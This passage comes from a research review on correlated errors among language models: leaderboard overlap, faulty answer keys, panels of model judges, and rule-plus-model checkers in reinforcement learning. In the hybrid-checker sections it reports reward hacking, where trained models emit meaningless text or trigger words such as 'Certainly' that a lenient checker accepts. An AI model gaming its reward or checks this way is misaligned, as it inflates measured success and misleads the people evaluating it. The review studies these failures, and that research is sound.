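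That result doesn't rule out shared mistakes, because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same misconception, the method treats the option they all choose as difficult and finds no remaining correlation. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost uncorrelated. When they added other vendors' models, correlation among the OpenAI models reappeared. They conclude that the leaderboard data can't show whether the models are nearly independent or so alike that the method misses the similarity.

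Goel and colleagues tested difficulty differently, grouping questions by how many models answered them correctly. They found about the same similarity in each group, and slightly more in the hardest. Unlike Jo and colleagues' difficulty measure, this grouping doesn't account for how tempting each wrong option is, which may be why the two studies reach different conclusions.

Faulty answer keys are another possible cause. Like the wrong labels discussed earlier, they can make accurate models seem to err together, and they could even produce the trend towards greater similarity among better models. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of questions and all the models answer those questions correctly. Two weak models both err on another 30% of questions, two strong models both err on another 3%, and each pair gives the same wrong answer in half of these cases. The weak pair would appear to agree on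 55% of its joint errors and the strong pair on 75%, although the real rate is 50% for both.

Several audits show that such faults are common enough to matter:

- *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that flawed questions in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, outnumbered the errors reported for leading models.
- *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that later benchmarks copy wrong labels from earlier ones, so the same fault can affect several supposedly separate tests.
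- Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol was marked wrong. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the model was at fault in only 4 of 152 cases. In the others, the question, the key or the grading program was at fault. One program gave no credit for a correct formula written in an equivalent form.

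The physics audit deliberately examined the most suspicious cases, so its proportions don't apply to all questions. Models agreeing on an answer that differs from the key also doesn't prove that the key is wrong. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), researchers checked three disputed questions by hand and found independent evidence of a wrong label for only one.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined the kind of event that Chen counted. Four models all gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 science problems. The researchers excluded two of these cases and traced the other four to shared conventions or assumptions. In one of the four, the models gave an energy per mole and the answer key gave the same quantity per gram, so whether they erred depends on what the question asked for. In another, they all made the same assumption about an accelerating object and got 2,500 revolutions instead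 of 3,536, which looks like a real shared mistake.

Chen reports no such check of the 17 mathematics problems. If nine of them had faulty answer keys or grading, correcting them would lower the all-wrong rate to about 2.4%, but it would also lower the predicted rate.

Shared training data is the most popular explanation for real shared mistakes. Most large models learn from much of the same public web, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites studies in which models repeated factual errors from their training text, though it adds that later training removes some common misconceptions. Two vendors' models can therefore learn the same error, but this evidence doesn't show how much of the measured overlap shared data causes. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models on separate collections of text, which none of the surveys did.

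The evidence is better on when in training models become alike. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree", and 95% of the answers to that prompt were "oak". Parikh also tested versions of a few open models saved after each stage of training. In one model, the share of answers that matched the most popular answer rose from 23% to 54% after fine-tuning on example responses, and later stages hardly changed it. Part of the rise came from the model learning to answer the question at all.

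The preference was partly present before fine-tuning. When Parikh compared about six popular answers per category, the untuned models already ranked the most popular one first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. So the original training text and the fine-tuning both seem to contribute. Goel and colleagues' results fit this account, because similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among fine-tuned models than among untuned ones. But models that prefer the same acceptable answer, such as "oak", don't necessarily make the same errors.

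Models can also become alike through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. If two vendors trained on outputs from a third company's model, both of their models might learn its mistakes. Goel and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing only models from different developers, but that doesn't exclude distillation between companies. None of the surveys tested for distillation. It could explain why the Google and Writer models were nearly identical, but so could a shared base model or an error in the leaderboard's records.

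Another theory is that good models develop similar internal representations of the world whatever their origin. Kim and colleagues suggest that this may explain their results, citing experiments in which researchers translated one model's representations of text into another's. However, they did not test whether models with more similar representations share more mistakes. The theory also predicts that models will be similar in what they get right, so explaining why they are wrong in the same way would require an additional reason.

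### What counts as a different architecture

Nearly all the models in these surveys are Transformers, which process text by relating each word to the others in view, so the different base architectures that Kim and colleagues record are mostly variants of one design. Models with the same base architecture often share a base model too, so the 7.6-point increase in agreement associated with a shared architecture may come from shared training.

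In one comparison, Goel and colleagues used CAPA, a score that is higher when models are more similar, to compare a Mamba model from the Falcon family with a Falcon Transformer and with Transformers from two other families, Llama and Mistral. Mamba's design differs substantially from a Transformer's. It reads text in order and keeps a running summary instead of relating all the words to one another.

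| Pair | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon Transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama or Mistral | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Falcon Transformer and Llama or Mistral | 0.02–0.04 | 0.16–0.17 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the two Falcon models, one a Transformer and the other a Mamba model, were indeed more alike than Transformers from different families. But the table also contains evidence that architecture matters. The Mamba model was less than half as similar to Llama and Mistral as the Falcon Transformer was, both before and after fine-tuning.

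A single Mamba model isn't enough to show whether differences in architecture separate models' errors. It may have differed from the Falcon Transformer in training data as well as design, and CAPA is lower for models that are less sure of their answers. Mamba and Transformer models are also both neural networks that learn to predict text, so they have much more in common with each other than either has with an equation solver or a schema test.

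## Experiments with panels of model judges

Several studies have compared the verdicts of a panel of language-model judges with human labels on the same items. The panels were usually more accurate than their average member but often no more accurate than their best, because judges from different vendors shared many mistakes.

### The 2024 proposal

In 2024, researchers who wanted a model to grade other models' answers usually chose one large model, GPT-4. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) instead proposed a panel of smaller models from different companies, and tested one made up of Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, each judge compared an answer with a reference answer, and the majority vote decided the panel's verdict. The table gives each judge's agreement with human graders, measured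 by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4. Its rankings of chat models were also closer to those of human voters, with a correlation of 0.92 compared with GPT-4's 0.82. The panel was also meant to reduce favouritism. On one set of questions, models received their most inflated scores when they graded themselves, and a panel dilutes that effect.

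These results are stronger evidence for using small judges instead of GPT-4 than for using a panel instead of a single judge. The panel's lead over its best member was only 0.014 on the first set and 0.004 on the second, and on the third Haiku alone did better. GPT-4 did poorly partly because of its instructions. When Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, about the same as GPT-3.5's.

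### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli tested a larger panel of nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives the panel the 2.18 effective votes mentioned earlier (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%.

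To estimate how well independent judges would have done, Kohli measured how often each judge gave each label, depending on which label was correct, at each of the three difficulty levels described earlier. Kohli then simulated judges that voted independently at those rates. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real majority.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The judges agreed unanimously on 319 pairs, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. Under independence, about 0.02% would have been wrong, so a unanimous verdict from this panel was far weaker evidence than it appeared.

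Kohli repeated the test on three other tasks:

| Task | Effective votes | Majority right | Best judge right | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main test | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second source | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| More plausible of two explanations | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better of two AI answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

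The panel had the fewest effective votes on the last task, the only one that involves judging AI outputs. On the main task, rewording the instructions, reversing the label order or adding randomness to the answers left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Choosing judges from different vendors helped little. The average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, although only two pairs of judges shared a family. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different vendors, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best judge from each family had only 1.93 effective votes.

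Kohli also tried three more sophisticated ways of combining the votes. The Dawid–Skene method, which needs no labels, lowered accuracy on the main task to 70.7% and raised it on the explanations task to 89.5%. Weighting judges by their accuracy changed the results by at most 0.2 points. Weights that also accounted for correlations between judges raised accuracy on AI answers to 94.1% but lowered it on explanations to 86.2%. The first two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one.

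Kohli concludes that the bottleneck is the shared errors rather than the voting method. The table suggests this is too strong. Giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed between a third and a half of the gap on every task except the main one. Identifying that judge would require labels, but so did the accuracy weights.

### Why a panel can beat the average judge and lose to the best

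In Kohli's main test, the average judge was right on 67.5% of pairs. The panel beat that average by 4.5 points but only matched the best judge. On two other tasks that used human labels, the panel lost to the best judge by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

Suppose judge A is wrong on 10 of 100 outputs, and judges B and C are each wrong on 25. B and C are both wrong on 15 outputs, and A and exactly one of them are wrong on two others. The majority vote is then wrong on 17 outputs, fewer than the judges' average of 20 but more than A's 10. Correlated errors are only part of the reason, because two weak judges can also outvote a strong one. If all three judges erred independently, the majority would still be wrong on 10 outputs, the same as A alone.

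Kohli reconciles the two studies by saying that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge. But they also published each member's results, and their panel narrowly beat its best member on two of the three sets of questions. The two studies are still compatible, because the three small judges in Verga and colleagues' tests were about equally good, so the panel had no outstanding member to outvote.

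A panel is most useful to someone who can't tell which judge is best. In Kohli's main test, the panel scored 72.0%, while a judge picked at random would have scored 67.5% on average and could have scored as low as 64.4%. With a few hundred labelled examples, someone might be able to identify a single judge that does better than the panel and costs a fraction as much to run.

### Ambiguous questions and majority labels

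Some of the sentence pairs have no clear answer. If 40 people choose one label, 35 another and 25 the third, a judge that chooses the second label isn't obviously mistaken, but Kohli's method counts that choice as an error. When several judges make this reasonable choice, they seem to share a mistake.

Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 were among the most ambiguous third of pairs, and in 22 the "correct" label had less than half of the human votes. Only five were in the least ambiguous third, making up 1.5% of the pairs in that third.

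Ambiguity explains less of the correlation. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing ten labels at random from the human answers to each pair, so that only ambiguity could make their errors coincide. On the three tasks with human labels, these panels had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, which implies an average correlation of 0.08 to 0.17, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. By this rough comparison, ambiguity could account for between a fifth and a half of the models' correlation, depending on the task. Even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine model judges had only 2.67 effective votes.

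*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the three tasks with 32 newer judges from ten companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Measured against majority labels, the 32 judges had 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes, no more than Kohli's nine judges had.

Li and colleagues then replaced the majority label with the full range of human answers. If 60 people choose one label, 30 another and 10 the third, an ideal panel would split its votes in the same proportions. They calculated that the 32 judges matched the human proportions as closely as 2.3 randomly chosen people would on the main task, and 3.8 and 3.4 on the others. Adding any number of similar judges would raise these figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. Majority labels therefore make the judges look somewhat more alike than they are, but even a large panel matches the human answers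 only as well as a few people would.

Another of their measures gives higher figures of 4.2 to 6.5, but much of the increase comes from its formula, which averages the squares of the correlations instead of the correlations themselves. If every pair of judges had a correlation of 0.4, the same very large panel would count as 2.5 votes under Kohli's formula and 6.25 under this one. When Li and colleagues kept the majority labels and changed only the formula, the number rose from about 2 to between 3.5 and 4.4, which is 40% to 70% of the total increase.

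Li and colleagues improved panels of the five or seven most accurate judges by replacing up to two of them with weaker judges whose errors were less similar. The best replacements raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points, depending on the task and panel size. These gains are probably overestimates because the researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items. Choosing panels this way also requires labeled data.

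### Low overlap and high correlation

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* reports low overlap between judges' errors, probably the best-known counterexample to Kohli's result. Its judges checked whether research reports and the records of coding agents met 2,458 specific requirements, with human labels for each. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, two judges' sets of errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% for the reports and 20.6% for the coding records.

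These percentages look low partly because the judges were accurate. If overlap is the number of items both judges get wrong divided by the number at least one gets wrong, two judges who are each wrong on 7.4% of items, about the average for the reports, would have an overlap of 4% if their errors were independent. The table converts both studies to the same measures, treating the judges in each as equally accurate.

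| Test | Errors per judge | Overlap if independent | Actual overlap | Correlation (phi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements, research reports | 7.4% | 4% | 16% | 0.22 |
| Requirements, coding records | 13% | 7% | 21% | 0.24 |
| Kohli, main test | 32% | 19% | 42% | 0.39 |

The rubric judges were less correlated than Kohli's judges, but they still shared errors about three to four times as often as independent judges would have. Overlap and correlation can rank pairs of judges in opposite orders. Two independent judges who each err on 40% of items have an overlap of 25% and a correlation of zero. If two judges each err on 5% of items and their overlap is 20%, their correlation is 0.30. The second pair looks more diverse when measured by overlap, but much less diverse when measured by correlation.

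The rubric study also pools good and bad outputs. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini and Claude tended to be too lenient. A strict judge errs mostly on good outputs and a lenient one mostly on bad outputs, so their errors rarely coincide. But Gemini and Claude might still often accept the same bad output, which would be a joint miss. The researchers removed ambiguous requirements before the test, which may also explain some of the difference from Kohli's results. They tried voting only among repeated verdicts from one judge, so the study doesn't show how much a panel of all three would have gained.

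Other results favour mixing families more directly. *Beyond Self-Checking* describes Sup, a system in which nine models check one another's answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The correlation between the model that wrote an answer and the model that checked it was 0.54 across families and 0.77 within them, a much larger difference than Kohli found. If these are correlations between errors and both models err on 55% of questions, a checker from the same family would also miss 90% of the questions the writer missed, and a checker from another family would miss 79%, which is still high.

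Sup answered 52.15% of 1,369 questions correctly, 7.41 percentage points more than the best single model. Choosing among complete answers based on the models' confidence would have gained 4.49 of those points. The rest came from combining valid parts of different answers. On three questions, this produced a correct answer even though every model had been wrong. Chen's ceiling, described earlier, applies only to methods that select one model's answer, so it doesn't rule out this result.

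*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check labels on 12,726 product descriptions. The 21 judges had an average error correlation of 0.36 and about 2.6 effective votes, close to Kohli's figures, but their majority vote was more accurate than any single judge. Three models from different families, each given one prompt, were right on 91.8% of the labels, compared with 89.9% for one model given three prompts.

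The way the correct labels were set inflates the panel's overall accuracy of 95.0%. When the panel agreed with the original label, as it did for 89% of the products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without expert review, which automatically counted as a success for the panel. An audit of 400 such cases found that 3% were wrong. Experts reviewed all 1,416 disagreements and sided with the panel in 786 (56%). Because the panel helped to set the labels, the comparison with individual judges also favours it.

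A more radical way to diversify a panel is to add a model that works differently. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. They took the 84 most confident errors that one decision model, Jev, made on tasks with rating scales. The three language-model judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. No panel they tried was significantly more accurate than its best judge.

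Some of these shared errors may be differences of opinion. Jev made 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, and the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of them. The Decider is also less different from the other judges than its output suggests, because its developers built it by fine-tuning a language model. Even so, the results suggest that changing how a judge reports its verdict may do little to change which items it gets wrong.

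### Correcting judges that accept too readily

Majority voting works badly when most judges are too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, then had all 14 judge whether each comment was valid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. About a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by every judge. If each judge had independently missed 80% of the invalid comments, all 14 would have missed the same comment only about 4% of the time.

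Their first remedy was a veto, which rejected a comment if at least four of the 14 judges did. With the veto, the panel caught 30.9% of invalid comments, up from 19.2% under majority voting, and still accepted 95.5% of valid ones. Among 1,000 comments of which 75 are invalid, the veto would let through about 52 invalid comments instead of 61, but would block about 42 valid ones. It can't catch invalid comments that every judge accepts.

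The second remedy estimates what share of a model's comments are valid, allowing for the judges' leniency. If g is that share, a judge's acceptance rate should be

acceptance rate = g × (share of valid comments accepted) + (1 − g) × (share of invalid comments accepted)

Suppose a judge accepts 97% of valid comments and 78% of invalid ones, and it accepts 95.5% of a new model's comments. Solving for g, the share of the new model's comments that are valid, gives about 92%. Such a lenient judge gives an imprecise estimate, because a one-point error in the acceptance rate changes g by about five points. Jain and colleagues therefore fitted the equation to all 14 judges and all 14 models at once, using human labels for some of the models to estimate the judges' rates.

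| Method | Largest error in the estimated share of valid comments |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 points |
| Veto by four of 14 | 2.8 points |
| Regression with no labelled models | 15.8 points |
| Regression with five labelled models | 1.2 points |

With one labelled model, the regression was about as good as the veto. Each labelled model required human verdicts on roughly 900 to 1,200 comments, and labelling five models took about 200 hours. The veto also needs labels, to choose its threshold. Jain and colleagues chose a threshold of four on the same data they used to measure the veto's error, so the 2.8-point error may be an underestimate.

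The regression helps to compare models but not to block a bad output, because it corrects an average and leaves the individual verdicts unchanged. It also assumes that a judge is equally lenient towards every model. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models similar to themselves, which suggests that this isn't always true.

### Weighting many weak checkers

The largest reported gain from combining learned checkers comes from Weaver, a system described in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025). A language model answers each question 100 times, and Weaver chooses one answer using scores from 33 checkers. Some checkers are language-model judges, and others are reward models, which are trained to score answers.

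Weaver first converts every score to a yes or a no and drops checkers that give the same verdict too often to be informative. It estimates each remaining checker's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. Accurate checkers agree with each other more often because they are right more often, so agreement rates across many pairs indicate which checkers are most reliable. Weaver then calculates the probability that each answer is correct, giving reliable checkers more weight, and selects the answer with the highest probability.

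Averaged over four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, the results were:

| Way of choosing an answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Highest unweighted average from ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| One leading reward model | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 answers | 91.9% |

Weaver needs labels for about 1% of the questions, mainly to estimate how many answers are correct and where to set the cut-offs. Learning the weights directly from so few labels reduced accuracy by about 20% on average compared with learning them from all the labels.

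The 15-point lead over a single reward model overstates what the extra checkers contribute, because that model came from a public ranking and wasn't the best one for each test. In a separate comparison, adding checkers improved on the most accurate single checker by at most 8.5%. The gains shrank as the number of checkers grew, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions.

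Weaver's success with weighting is consistent with Kohli's small gains from it. The success rates of Weaver's checkers differed by as much as 37.5 points, so weighting could reduce the influence of the bad ones, whereas all the judges in Kohli's main test were between 64% and 72% accurate. Weaver's task also left more room for error. It had to pick one correct answer from 100, so it could misjudge many of the others without affecting the result, whereas a checker that must accept or reject a single output gets the result wrong whenever it misjudges that output.

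Weaver makes the same independence assumption as Dawid–Skene, so it may treat a shared bias as accuracy. In *Weaver*, a plain-language account, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen report that when at least 20 checkers agreed on a difficult science question, they were right 91% of the time. The other 9% are errors that most of the panel shared, and weights based on agreement alone can't identify them.

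*JABER* (2026), a method for checking dataset labels, tries to avoid this mistake by accounting for the possibility that judges may agree because they share a bias. After each verdict, it updates the probability of a shared bias together with the probability that the label is correct.

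## Experiments that combine rules and models to check answers

Rule-based checkers reject many correct answers because of how the answers are written, so several research groups have added a learned checker that can accept answers the rules reject. This usually helps, but the learned checker also accepts some wrong answers, and a model trained against the two checkers can learn to produce those answers.

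Most of these experiments concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model being trained writes several answers to a question, a checker compares each one with a reference answer, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. The checker only has to decide whether two answers are equivalent, so its error rates don't apply to checks that have no reference answer.

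### How many correct answers the rules reject

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on a strong open model's answers to four sets of mathematics problems. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, and these agreed closely with human verdicts on a sample of 1,000 (a kappa of 0.93).

Precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, was at least 99% for every checker on every set. Recall, the share of right answers that a checker accepted, was much lower:

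| Checker | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% |

VERL mostly compares strings, while the other two checkers also interpret mathematical notation. Even so, the rules rejected an answer of 45° because the reference answer was π/4, the same angle in radians. On a set of general science questions, the three checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers.

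The rules also rejected a larger share of the correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve harder problems whose answers are more complicated to write. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

### Letting a model overrule a rejection

Huang and colleagues built a hybrid checker that applies rules first and treats their acceptances as final. A language model then checks only the answers that the rules reject, and can accept them. This cascade therefore accepts any answer that either checker would accept.

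One experiment paired the Hugging Face rules with a small reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters. Across the four datasets, adding the model raised average recall by about 3 points to 96% but lowered average precision from 99.5% to 98.0%. The model alone accepted only 72% to 78% of the correct answers, partly because it reasoned too long about easy comparisons.

The average hides a poor trade on the hardest set, where the hybrid's precision was 95.4%. The published rates imply these changes when the model joins the rules:

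| Problem set | Extra right answers accepted, per 1,000 right answers | Extra wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 25 | 7 |
| DeepscaleR | 33 | 9 |
| ORZ-Math | 26 | 8 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 26 | 33 |

The same rates show how much the two checkers' errors overlap. On Skywork-OR1, the rules rejected 12.3% of correct answers and the model rejected 27.9%. If these errors were independent, both would have rejected 3.4% of correct answers, but both rejected 9.7%. That is a correlation of about 0.43, slightly higher than the average between Kohli's nine judges. On the other three sets, the correlation was only 0.11 to 0.17. A rule and a model can therefore have weakly correlated errors on ordinary answers and still fail together on difficult ones, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict.

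Requiring both checkers to accept an answer would have made little sense here, because it would have rejected 24% to 31% of the correct answers, depending on the set.

### The hybrid in training

Huang and colleagues then trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B, using different checkers to supply the reward. With the Hugging Face rules alone, its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 41.0 to 55.0. With the hybrid, it reached 57.3, and training took 25.7% longer. These averages come from the best point in each run, so some of the 2.3-point difference may be luck. But Gupta and Joshi report similar gains, of 2.6 to 2.8 points, from TinyV, which also uses a small model to review answers that the rules reject.

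Huang and colleagues expected a more accurate learned checker to help more. They fine-tuned the small reasoning model on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts, and also tried two checkers that other groups had trained. The table gives each checker's precision and recall on answers that the rules had rejected. A separate test used six patterns of worthless answers designed to fool a checker, and the fourth column shows how often the most effective pattern succeeded.

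| Learned checker in the hybrid | Precision | Recall | Fooled by the most effective pattern | Exploited in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reasoning model, not fine-tuned | 68% | 49% | 25.5% | no |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | 35.0% | yes |
| general-verifier | 90% | 86% | 28.5% | no |
| xVerify-3B | 90% | 78% | 1.1% | no |

With the fine-tuned checker, the reward rose sharply after about 450 training steps, but GPT-4o marked fewer answers correct when it graded samples of them. Qwen2.5-7B had learned to reply with a single symbol or long stretches of meaningless text, which the checker accepted. The model's best average was 55.6, barely better than with rules alone. When the researchers trained it on Skywork-OR1 instead, its average was 55.5 with the fine-tuned checker and 58.7 with the rules. On science questions, training with the fine-tuned checker left the model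 slightly worse than before.

Static accuracy predicted these results poorly. The fine-tuned checker had higher precision and recall than the original, but of the two, only it was exploited. Training with general-verifier, which was also far more accurate than the original, produced an average of 57.0, about the same as the original's 57.3.

The test with worthless answers only partly predicted which checkers Qwen2.5-7B would exploit. It correctly identified xVerify-3B as robust and the fine-tuned checker as the weakest of the four, but the worthless answers also fooled two checkers that Qwen2.5-7B never exploited. Huang and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-7B was too weak to find the original checker's weaknesses, in which case a stronger model might find them. They recommend checkers like xVerify, which give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning, because a misleading answer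 then has less text to influence. That advice rests on a single training experiment with xVerify-3B.

### Why the weaker checker sets the limit

When a hybrid accepts any answer that either checker accepts, a strict checker can't make up for a lenient one. Suppose the rules accept 5 of every 1,000 wrong answers and the learned checker accepts 20 of the others, so the hybrid passes 25. If the model in training then switches to a kind of wrong answer that the learned checker accepts nine times in ten, the hybrid passes about 900 of every 1,000, even though the rules still reject nearly all of them.

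Training also makes the model produce more of the wrong answers that the hybrid checker accepts. The usual method, GRPO, scores each answer by subtracting its group's average reward from its own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong and the checker accepts one. That answer scores +2.65 and the others −0.38, so training strongly reinforces it.

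A static test can easily miss the weakness. If one output in 10,000 has a form that fools the checker, a checker that always accepts that form loses at most 0.01 percentage points of measured accuracy. But Huang and colleagues generated 8,192 answers at every training step, so an output that rare would appear nearly once per step on average, and each reward would make it more common.

Even without training a model, a system can create a weaker version of the same pressure by regenerating an output until the checkers accept it. If a hybrid checker passes 2% of wrong outputs and the system makes ten independent attempts at a question it always gets wrong, there is about an 18% chance that a wrong output is accepted.

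### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by adding known errors to a perfect checker. They trained models on sums whose correct answers are always known, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. So did a rule that rejected right answers in one common format, because the model learned to avoid the format. Systematic false accepts did lasting damage:

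- When the checker accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. The model then had little reason to improve, and its accuracy levelled off.
- When the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly sound reasoning. According to Gupta and Joshi, its final accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker.
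- When the word was "python", the model began writing code-like text with an invented result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

In one comparison, the checker that made fewer mistakes did more harm to training. It accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct answer, and training collapsed. Another version accepted wrong answers on both sides and so made more mistakes, but training only plateaued.

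These experiments support using rules that are too strict rather than models that are too lenient, at least as a source of reward. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the rules' ordinary false rejects slowed training and lowered final accuracy.

A model can also improve the reward without being able to accept answers itself. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends a small model about 10% of the answers that the rules reject, uses its verdicts to estimate how often the rules reject correct answers, and adjusts training accordingly. This gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rules alone. The method hasn't been tested against false accepts that a model being trained can learn to trigger.

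*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that detecting wrongly accepted answers generally requires information beyond what can be observed during training. Huang and colleagues first saw signs of the problem in their own training when the reward surged but test scores barely improved, and they confirmed it by having GPT-4o grade samples independently. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some answers and using the results to correct training, which reduced accepted errors in their experiments.

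### Adding scores and ranking within verdicts

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared rule-based checkers with a reward model like those in Weaver, using 750 answers to problems chosen because they are hard to check. The best rule-based checker accepted 68.4% of right answers and no wrong ones. With a lenient cut-off, the reward model accepted 91.7% of right answers but also 46.4% of wrong ones.

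A weighted sum is the obvious way to combine a rule with a reward model, but a high score from the model can then outweigh a rejection by the rule. Suppose the rule gives 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, with a weight of 0.1, and the reward model gives scores from 0 to 1, with a weight of 0.9. A rejected answer that the model scores at 0.9 gets a total of 0.81, while an accepted answer that it scores at 0.5 gets 0.55.

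HERO, which Tao and colleagues propose, uses rules to set the range of an answer's reward and a reward model to set its position within that range. In the narrowest setting, answers that the rules reject receive between −0.05 and 0.05, and answers they accept receive between 0.95 and 1.05. If the reward model scores three rejected answers 2, 5 and 8, they receive −0.05, 0 and 0.05. Two accepted answers that score 3 and 6 receive 0.95 and 1.05. A rejected answer therefore never receives more than an accepted one, whatever its score. HERO also gives more weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

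The table shows the results of training a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers.

| Source of reward | Four tests with easily checked answers | Test with hard-to-check answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Rules alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Weighted sum, three different weights | 55.9–58.7 | 60.2–61.4 |
| HERO without the weighting of questions | 60.8 | 69.4 |
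| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The weighted sum beat the rules alone by at most 0.4 points. HERO gained 3.7 points on the first group of tests and 12.2 on the other, and it kept most of this improvement without the weighting of questions. A reward model ten times larger made little difference, so how the rules and model were combined seems to have mattered more than the quality of the learned checker.

Tao and colleagues attribute the weighted sum's poor results to noisy scores that make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. Noise may not be the only reason, because giving the rules 90% of the weight produced the worst result on the easily checked tests. That weighting should have preserved the rules' verdicts best, at least if the scores were on a similar scale.

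HERO's advantage also depends on the training data. When the training problems had hard-to-check answers, HERO scored 56.8 on the easily checked tests, compared with 55.1 for the reward model alone and 47.4 for the rules. On the hard-to-check test, all three scored between 58.4 and 59.2.

When the rules wrongly reject a right answer, the hybrid that Huang and colleagues used can still give it full credit, whereas HERO scores it below every accepted answer to the same question. The benefit of HERO's approach is that the reward model can't raise a rejected wrong answer above an accepted one.

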